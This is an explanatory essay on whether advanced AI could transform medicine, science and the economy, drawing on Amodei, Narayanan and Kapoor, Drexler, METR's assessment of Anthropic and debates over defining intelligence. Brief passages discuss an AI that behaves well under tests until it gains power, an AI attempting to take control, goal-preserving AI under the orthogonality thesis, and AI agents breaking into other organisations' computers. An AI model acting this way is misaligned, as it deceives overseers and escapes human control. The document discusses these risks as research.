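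He also thinks AI could double the industry's success rate, from around 8 percent to 16. That would increase the number of drugs that reach patients, though no single drug would arrive sooner. Imagine a company that always has 100 programmes running, each lasting the full 12 years. It starts about 8.3 programmes a year, and 0.7 of them eventually succeed. If each programme lasts 7.2 years and 16 percent succeed, it gets about 2.2 new drugs a year, more than three times as many. These figures are only illustrative, because real programmes often fail early. Better choices could thus achieve more than faster work, but Narasimhan said AI had largely not solved one of the hardest choices, whether a given biological target is the right one for a drug to act on.

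Amodei is far more hopeful about the trials. He argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The number of patients a trial needs does fall roughly with the square of the effect size, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks they arguably should have done so in about two. He thinks a drug that works very well could go from start to finish in around a year, as shown in the last row of the table.

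COVID-19 was an unusually favourable case because people were catching it so fast that a trial could show within months whether a vaccine worked, and scientists had already studied related viruses for years. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would have to be tested in people who are still healthy, and even a perfect drug would show little benefit until some of the untreated participants became ill. For ageing, Amodei thinks researchers may above all need a reliable biological marker of how fast a person is ageing, so that they need not wait decades for deaths. Someone would first have to show that treatments which improve the marker also lengthen life. Clever analysis of old blood samples from people whose later health is known could help to choose the marker, but it could not show what a new drug would do.

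### What Amodei has said since

In September 2026 Amodei said that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). His remark followed Claude's discovery of what may be a new gene-editing mechanism. According to the Chinese outlet Jiemian News (界面新闻, 2026), he made the forecast conditional on using AI at every stage of biomedical research and development. The condition matters because any stage that stays slow limits the whole programme.

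Amodei went further in a November video for prospective Anthropic shareholders. He said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and he thought this would take less than a decade. Constantin (2026) reported in *Can AI cure cancer?* that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible for cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness. Amodei's date has hardly changed since 2024, when he thought the breakthroughs might come in 7 to 12 years if powerful AI arrived early. But in 2024 he called his predictions guesses, expected some rare cancers to persist, and thought existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse.

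If a drug still needs seven years of biological testing, as in Narasimhan's figures, it has to start that testing by late 2029 to reach patients by late 2036. Researchers would then have about three years to design cures for some of the hardest diseases in medicine, and most of those drugs would have to work. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on much shorter trials. But in October 2025, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who works on life sciences at Anthropic, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that AI could not speed up clinical trials.

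### Where thinking is nearly enough

Mathematicians don't have to wait for trials, and AI has advanced very fast in mathematics. In November 2026, Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and Rubinstein's machine checks confirmed it. Genewein and colleagues list two more AI proofs from that year. One shows that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The other proves the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that AI agents were also solving several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems every month.

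The company observed that most recent discoveries by AI had been in areas where people can check results relatively quickly. An AI can try thousands of approaches to a proof and discard the bad ones within hours, whereas a drug company may need years to learn that one idea was wrong. Mathematicians had tried for more than 160 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, before Alpöge and Claude proved it. Such results do not refute Kelly, whose examples were all problems that need data from the physical world.

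AI research lies in between. Genewein and colleagues point out that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. Training a large model takes a long time, even without a laboratory or factory. They add that more capable AI may need fewer experiments because it forms better hypotheses, which is the argument of *Think Twice* applied to computer science.

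### Proteins, chemicals and queues

Anthropic's protein experiment tested that argument in biology. The company asked Claude to design small proteins that latch onto 15 target proteins, as many medicines do. Claude worked in runs of 24 or 48 hours, using specialised design programs that other researchers had built. Two outside companies then made and tested its 1,320 designs, and 354 of them worked, covering 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was between 22 and 35 percent, depending on the model and set-up, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic gives as typical.

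At a success rate of 12.5 percent, a laboratory has to test eight designs on average to find one that works, compared with about three at 35 percent. Better design therefore reduced the number of experiments, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself and the typical rate comes from other teams' work. But the tests still take weeks, and a laboratory can test eight designs at the same time, so the higher success rate saves more money than time. Most of the time saved was in the design work, which can take a specialist weeks or months.

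None of Claude's 90 designs for one large, smooth bacterial protein was confirmed to work. On another difficult target, the less capable of the two models succeeded and the more capable one failed, for reasons Anthropic could not explain. Nobody knew these results until the laboratory reported them. Even a protein that binds tightly is only a first step towards a drug.

In a test described in the same report, Anthropic gave Claude the raw data from a routine chemical analysis. Claude finished within 25 minutes and closely matched the laboratory's results, while the laboratory finished its report four days after the first measurement. The laboratory's staff had spent only about two minutes processing each of the main spectra, so most of the four days probably went to waiting for someone to be free. Such delays are common in science, and AI can remove them without speeding up any chemical reaction.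 Kelly's argument applies only to the time that natural processes take.

### Drugs in trials and robots in laboratories

AI-designed drugs still have a short track record. In *Anthropic's new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process* (Tech Brew, 2025), Kauderer-Abrams said that the first wave was just entering early clinical trials and that it was too soon to judge. One of the most advanced is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule, and had a candidate after about 18 months. The first results on whether it helped patients came more than three years later, from a trial of 71 people. Those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost a little. The trial was too small and short to establish that the drug works, and larger trials take longer.

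At Bristol Myers Squibb, AI screens all small-molecule drug candidates before they reach a laboratory. The company aims to cut development times by 30 percent, and its chief executive, Chris Boerner, told MedCity News that it was well on the way to beating that target. A 30 percent cut makes development about 1.4 times as fast, the same gain as removing all three years of thinking from the ten-year programme. Boerner also warned the industry against promising to cure cancer "in our lifetime".

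Robots can shorten the wait between experiments. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley described an automated laboratory that planned and made inorganic materials around the clock, and reported 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists examined the data and argued that the system had misidentified many of its products and had made nothing new. The robots had sped up production far more than they had sped up reliable identification of the products. Better analysis could fix much of this problem, so more intelligence should help here.

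Anthropic expects a great deal from intelligence, but it has evidently decided that it also needs a laboratory, and has begun doing experiments itself. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported that the company's biology work now goes beyond computer evaluations. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations and the company's own search for drugs, including treatments for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

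### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), provides the best controlled evidence on whether AI advice helps people do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no biology laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus widely used in gene therapy.

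Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance would produce. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69 percent, compared with 55 percent of the others), and they did so about six days sooner. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Combining results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

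So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With the completion rate they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models don't give beginners a very large benefit, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

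The participants' experiences suggest why models that beat experts on written biology tests helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to show than to describe. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and the beginners could not tell. An expert might have noticed these errors and asked better questions, so the results may not apply to trained scientists. The trial also did not test whether a brilliant scientist needs fewer experiments, because the participants were learning established procedures.

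The trial cannot show how much the models of late 2026 would help the same beginners. Better models should give wrong DNA sequences less often, and a year after the trial Claude was designing new proteins that worked. Hong and colleagues also expected better interfaces and tools that automate laboratory work to change the result. Without such tools, even a beginner with a perfect adviser would still have to learn to handle a pipette and keep the cells free of bacteria.

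## The case that power comes from tools, institutions and permission

After a drug passes its trials, a regulator still has to approve it, a factory has to make it and doctors have to prescribe it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that steps like these limit AI's effects far more than any shortage of intelligence. In September 2025 they added a guide on their site of the same name, partly to correct readers who took "normal" to mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy, but under human control.

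### People with tools

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Henrich, trace human power to accumulated knowledge and tools more than to brains. They argue that we are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. They regard AI as another such tool, so they would judge whether AI will outclass us by comparing AI working alone with people who use AI. Better AI improves the performance of both.

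No mind better than ours was around to use these tools, so this history doesn't show that such a mind would gain only a little from them. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that in chess, a person with a good program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. People with AI outperform AI alone only where the person still contributes something. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few important tasks to resemble chess, and they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

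The blogger Scott Alexander disagreed in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents soon outdo people at virtually every task. He argued that our ancestors on the African savanna were under no pressure to become the best possible forecasters, so we have no reason to think we are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had ignored their premise. They had never claimed that biology sets the limit, and they think the best achievable forecast depends on the available data, training and tools. Their answer corrects Alexander's reading but leaves open whether a different kind of mind would get more out of the same data and tools.

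### From the laboratory to the workplace

*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, describes four stages by which AI changes an economy. Researchers improve the models, companies build products on them, people try out the products, and organisations rearrange their work. Software engineers have reached the third stage. In the fourth, each team might have its own custom-made programs instead of sharing one with a billion other users. Narayanan expects this last stage to take decades.

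He uses electricity as his model. At first, factory owners simply replaced their steam engines with electric power and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, once owners had redesigned their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. In 1998, More had used a similar delay with computers to predict gradual effects.

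The comparison with electricity has a weakness, because AI can help organisations adapt to it. It can rewrite old software, train staff and draft new procedures, whereas electricity could not help anyone redesign a factory. A new company can also organise itself around AI from the start. Both should shorten the fourth stage, but they will help less where the delay comes from laws or public bodies. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious.

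Where mistakes can seriously harm people, the earlier stages are slow too. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants are likely to reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why institutions are cautious. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected the doctor's diagnosis.

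Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of trial and improvement, while AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned within hours to beat everyone at chess. AlphaZero could lose any number of games against itself without hurting anybody. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons for delays like the one with self-driving cars, which are that developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from and that people may not want to be test subjects.

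Unreliable AI also deters companies in less dangerous fields. An agent that scores 70 percent on a test may succeed every time at 70 percent of the tasks, which a company can then safely give it. Or it may fail unpredictably three times in ten at any of the tasks, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team examined models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes consistency and the ability to recognise one's own failures, rose by only five or ten percentage points. Better models could close this gap, so it is weaker evidence than air traffic control that the main limits lie outside the AI.

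### Would self-improvement remove the limits?

Alexander's main objection concerned recursive self-improvement, the loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. He expected this loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had misidentified the source of their disagreement. They had hardly mentioned self-improvement because they thought it could not remove limits outside the AI. For example, a model that had improved its own design would still need a hospital's permission to read patient records or provide treatment.

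In his keynote, Narayanan treated self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence as four separate achievements, none of which guarantees another. He added that people use "self-improvement" for very different things. It can mean a program that tries many small adjustments to a model and keeps the ones that work, or a system that replaces the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas go into AI.

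He expected near-term self-improvement to bring gains in speed and efficiency, which a computer can measure, but not necessarily in creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis months later fits this distinction because a computer could check it, but finding it very likely took creativity.

Some outside limits are also firmer than others. Chaos prevents any mind from forecasting the exact weather a year ahead. Amodei argues that clinical trials, Narayanan's other example, would be shorter if drugs worked much better. Legislatures can also change the rules for trials. A defender of the strong thesis can accept the limit on weather forecasting and still expect a superintelligence to design better drugs and persuade legislators to change the trial rules.

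Narayanan and Kapoor also attach more importance to self-improvement than their reply to Alexander suggests. In a footnote to their guide, they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan wrote that increasingly capable AI need not be dangerous while people remain involved at enough points in the process, but that "full" self-improvement could end that involvement. He thought it a better target for regulation than superintelligence. He therefore treats a closed loop of AI research as a real safety danger, though he still expects outside limits to hold in the economy.

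Other critics doubt that history is a good guide. *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), a review in Prospect, describes AI as far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a blog post that overlaps heavily with Alexander's points, says Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence against its argument. In the EA Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, one participant objected to the word "normal" because Narayanan seemed to be imagining AI that could eventually run a whole company without human input.

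### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the molecular assemblers in Bostrom's scenarios, had already questioned whether advanced AI would be a single mind. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) observed that studies of advanced AI usually imagine a rational agent pursuing goals, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. Drexler proposed looking instead at how developers produce AI systems through research and at the tasks those systems perform, which he calls services. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes each service as delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, translates the document and stops.

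In the workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) argued that as AI automates more of the tasks that make up research, technology will begin to improve itself. Eventually there would be services for nearly everything people do and more, including developing new services. Together they would be as general as the single mind other writers imagine, and an agent would be one of the products they could supply. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, published by EA Global (2018), Drexler called this the short path to superintelligence.

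Drexler therefore agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that advanced AI need not be one mind with its own plans, and all three look for safety in how people combine and restrict AI systems. But Drexler accepts that superintelligence and a self-improving research process are possible. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and give much more weight to how slowly the world outside the laboratory changes. Drexler's AI services could change the world very quickly even if no AI sought power, and whoever controlled the services would be very powerful.

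The AI of 2026 partly fits Drexler's picture. Claude both proves theorems and designs proteins, work that many separate services could do under his scheme. For the proteins, though, Claude relied on specialised design programs. AI companies also sell agents as products, as Drexler expected. His bounded services are less suited to goals without a natural end. Someone who wants a profitable company needs decisions every day for years, and may prefer one agent that handles everything to a hundred services that need instructions.

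### Why people might hand over control

A capable AI may not have to seize power if people keep giving it more. Suppose a manager lets an AI approve small purchases. It does this well and saves time, so the manager lets it approve larger ones. Competitors then have to do the same or put up with slower decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over economies and governments in this way even if no AI plotted against them. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work, and they would depend on it less as AI did more of that work.

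Narayanan and Kapoor provide some support for this argument. They write that when a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, either the person tends to start approving decisions without checking them or the company loses to a less careful rival. They also call letting AI do larger jobs from start to finish an "ever-present temptation". They expect the risks to limit this, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. For example, the self-driving company Cruise was less cautious than its rival Waymo, had worse safety results, lost its licence and fell behind. They also expect organisations to want to see a system do well in minor matters before they trust it with important ones.

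This check works best when people can see a mistake and blame the company responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that neither markets nor regulators have done enough about social media, partly because it is hard to prove what harm a product has caused. Early tests would also miss an AI that behaved well until it had enough power to stop doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem, which developers can handle with tests, monitoring and other AI systems. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although fear of a faster enemy may be the strongest reason to stop asking for human approval.

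In his keynote, Narayanan relied less on such automatic checks. He said that a future in which AIs own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian even if the AIs had good goals, and that preventing it would take policy, politics and hard work. He also warned that people who use AI for tasks they have not mastered may lose the skill they have. He shares some of his critics' fear that people will hand too much over to AI, but rejects the view that this is inevitable.

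### Adoption in 2026

The American figures for late 2026 look much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. About a quarter of businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures cited in Fortune's December article *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that had not grown.

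The number of people who use AI is also a poor measure of how much they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that AI makes an hour of work done with it about 25 percent more productive. At that rate, people would have to use AI in 40 percent of all working hours to raise output per hour by 10 percent.

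Slow adoption is good evidence that a new capability does not transform an economy by itself, but much weaker evidence of why. Firms may need years to reorganise, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, or they may be waiting for AI that makes fewer mistakes, in which case a better model could speed up adoption considerably. The productivity figure doesn't settle this, because an effect of half a percentage point would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

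National averages also leave out much of what AI can do for a few users, or without anyone's consent. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds nothing measurable to output per hour, and the AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did not need those organisations to adopt AI first. A few companies could gain a lot of power from AI even if most firms hardly used it.

### AI research at Anthropic

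The companies that develop AI have adopted it much faster. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared programs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

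*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a small team's 11-week study of Anthropic. The team examined the performance of released and unreleased models, the company's computing power and staffing, and surveys of its employees, about 15 of whom they also interviewed. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help. This figure is separate from the share of code that Claude writes. The team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

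The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Anthropic also left most of the evidence that METR found most informative out of the public version, saying it could help competitors. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Even so, the assessment bears directly on whether more thinking makes computers improve faster. Hanson looked for evidence of this in 1998 and found little.

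If AI writes most of the code, research does not speed up as much as coding does. Narayanan estimates that coding was about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest included deciding what to build, testing it and maintaining it. Even if coding took no time, the whole job would be only 1.5 times as fast. A LessWrong discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa includes a similar observation about product development, that a team can now try more ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

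In his September note, Narayanan also warned that researchers who consult similar models may end up with similar ideas. Each researcher would then produce more, but the field would advance no faster. METR's estimate counts against this for now, because it concerns how fast the models improved rather than how much code people produced. However, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to the open-ended research Narayanan has in mind.

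Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Cotra (2026) added in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The acceleration compounds only if each increase in speed brings about the next, and one doubling is not enough to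 show that it will.

Computing power could break the chain, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI, and computing power means the computers available for research. If both double, progress is twice as fast. If only labour doubles, progress is about 1.46 times as fast, and ten times as much labour makes it only about 3.5 times as fast.

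METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more computers for experiments, and that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration once those computers are included. If he is right, even an AI that improves itself would depend on chips, which its owner has to buy and a government can restrict.

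## Is intelligence one quantity?

Tadepalli's model has one term for labour, so it represents an AI that writes code brilliantly but chooses experiments badly with a single number. Much of the debate about superintelligence similarly treats intelligence as something a mind has more or less of. Members of the Extropians mailing list were already arguing about whether to treat it this way in December 1996.

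Yudkowsky offered the list what he called a technical definition of smartness. It covers what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. Most people recognise a face at once but work through a page of algebra line by line, and a smarter mind might grasp the algebra at once too. In what he admitted was about thirty seconds of thought, Yudkowsky imagined a mind so far beyond ours that it could take in all of human knowledge "in a single flash of experience".

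Eric Watt Forste, another member, replied the next day that this "measure" offered no way to measure anything. He increasingly believed that "intelligence" is a cluster of distinct skills that nobody has yet separated. He wrote that even desktop computers had no general benchmark, and that when people asked him to optimise a program, he had to ask which aspect to improve, because improving one usually made another worse.

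Yudkowsky accepted that people have different kinds of skill, and described himself as good at tracing single causal links but unable to form long chains of them. "Nonetheless, my PowerCenter 120 beats my old Plus," he added, comparing a new computer with one about ten years older. The comparison works because the new machine was better in almost every way, so nobody had to weigh speed against memory. Forste's objection matters when each machine is better at something different.

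A day later Yudkowsky suggested that one system is smarter than another if it can solve more problems, or solve them more elegantly. But someone still has to choose the problems and decide how much each one counts.

### Kelly's many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, the critic of thinkism, made the same objection in a 2017 essay for the online magazine Backchannel. Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He pointed out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expected engineers to build many new kinds of mind, each better than ours in some respects. He did not expect any one of them to beat us at everything, because a design meant to do everything involves compromises and does each thing less well than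 a specialized design. He compared this to physical work, where no single machine can outdo an average person at every task.

People control what happens to the wood a squirrel lives in, even though the squirrel's memory makes it better at finding acorns. An AI could likewise be worse than people at many things and still win a contest that depended on other abilities. A general system can also use specialist programs as tools, as Claude did when it designed proteins, which weakens Kelly's point about compromises.

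In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) agrees that intelligence has many dimensions. In a footnote, he takes "more intelligent" to mean better on at least one dimension and worse on none. Kelly was therefore wrong to call the idea of an AI smarter than people meaningless. But the rule is so strict that it cannot rank a person above a squirrel.

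### A formula for intelligence

A single scale becomes possible once someone decides how much each task counts. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, did this for every task a computer could simulate. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

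Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of the agent π |
| π | The agent, a rule that chooses each action from everything it has seen and done so far |
| μ | An environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward |
| E | All environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
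| V(μ, π) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1 |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| Σ | The sum of all the results |

Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. One that takes 5 bits to describe has a weight of 1/32, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million. Legg and Hutter based this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

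Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it can only play chess, which takes a fairly long program to describe. A crude program that records which actions have worked and usually repeats the best one scores higher. Legg and Hutter were not sure that people would do well compared with some learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information.

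The formula combines many abilities into one number, but the ranking depends on the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to set the weights. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. Changing the language can lengthen a description by at most a fixed number of bits, but if that number is 20, an environment's weight can change by a factor of about a million. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, acknowledge that the choice of language may matter in practice. No one can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter meant the formula as a definition and left practical tests for later.

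### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. His measure accounts for the range of tasks, the system's initial knowledge, how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks differ from those it has already encountered. He argued that developers can raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent, by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. In principle, a program could play a video game very well by looking up each situation in an enormous table of good moves, and be useless at everything else.

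His real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

Suppose two people speak Russian equally well, but one learned it in six months and the other took six years. An employer who needs a Russian translator can hire either. If the job is in a country whose language neither of them knows, the fast learner is the better choice. The fast learner would be more intelligent under Chollet's definition. That definition fits the argument about experiments, because a mind that learns efficiently needs fewer of them. Fast learning also raises an agent's score under Legg and Hutter's formula, since the agent loses reward while it learns, but knowledge built in by a programmer counts as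 much as knowledge the agent learned itself.

Chollet also thought it made no sense to aim for intelligence across all possible tasks. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest computer methods. He therefore preferred to measure AI on the range of tasks that people can do.

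*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion of his definition, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning. Henry Molaison is a difficult case for the definition because, after brain surgery in 1953, he could hardly form any lasting memories of facts or events but still scored above average on intelligence tests.

### When the definition settles the argument

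As Patel found with Stalin, the strong thesis is true by definition if intelligence means success at reaching goals. If intelligence means doing well on tests, the thesis could be false, and researchers can check whether high scorers reach their goals, for instance by comparing people's test scores with their earnings.

Legg and Hutter avoid the crudest form of this problem because their definition requires an intelligent agent to do well on average, not in every case. In one of their examples, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table and offers them to you one at a time. You soon learn that you get the money if you say yes, so you say yes to the thirteenth note, and the stranger shoots you. A less intelligent person who missed the pattern might have said no and survived. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what you knew.

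The strong thesis requires an AI to succeed in one particular environment, our world. No environment can give a total reward above 1, so one that takes 1,000 bits to describe adds at most 2^(−1000) to an agent's score. A full description of our world would probably be far longer than that. An agent could therefore score very close to the maximum and still fail completely in our world.

Legg and Hutter cite proofs that AIXI, the hypothetical agent with the highest possible score, eventually learns to do as well as possible in many kinds of environment, including some where an agent can always recover from its mistakes. But an AI that tries to take control and fails may be switched off before it can learn from the attempt. So even on this definition, the claim that a superintelligence would get what it wants needs evidence about our world.

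### Two meanings in the argument for risk

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, found an ambiguity of this kind in the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. The first of the argument's two premises is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal.

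Müller and Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, argue that the premise about losing control requires general intelligence like ours but greater. They reason that people can reflect on their goals and change them, so a mind with more general intelligence should be able to as well. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, has plenty of instrumental intelligence within the game, but it is harmless because it processes nothing beyond the board.

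Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved AlphaGo. People who warn about AI suppose that such a system might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but would never think that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it could think of the robbery but not of the promise.

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because looking beyond the board is a way to win more games. The program could consider whether keeping promises is better, but it would conclude that it isn't, because to this program "better" means winning more at Go. An AI that wanted only paperclips would likewise judge a new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce, and would nearly always keep the goal it had.

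Häggström allows for one possible exception. There might be moral truths that don't depend on anyone's goals, and any sufficiently intelligent mind might discover them and feel bound to act on them. He is sceptical of this but does not rule it out. His reply is strongest for an AI with a single fixed goal. Today's models acquire many tendencies in training, some of which conflict, so they may be less single-minded than his paperclip maker.

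Yudkowsky's early belief that greater minds would be more ethical put him on the side Müller and Cannon now take. When Yudkowsky defended the belief in the December 1996 exchange, Damien Sullivan wrote that he remained "highly unconvinced". Yudkowsky has since abandoned it.

Müller and Cannon agree with Häggström that a superintelligent AI would be out of human control. They think each premise is true if it uses the right sense of intelligence. Their dispute with Häggström is therefore about what such an AI would want. Neither side examines whether intelligence would be enough for it to get what it wants.

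### Common factors in people and in models

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general factor, called *g*, explains this. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests.

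Some arithmetic shows what this means. Suppose there are twelve tests and each pair has the same correlation *r*, which is 0 for unrelated scores and 1 for scores that rise and fall exactly together. Then:

share explained by the first factor = (1 + 11*r*) / 12

The share rises from about 8 percent when *r* is 0 to 100 percent when *r* is 1. A share of 50 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, which is low enough that many people can be good at one thing and bad at another.

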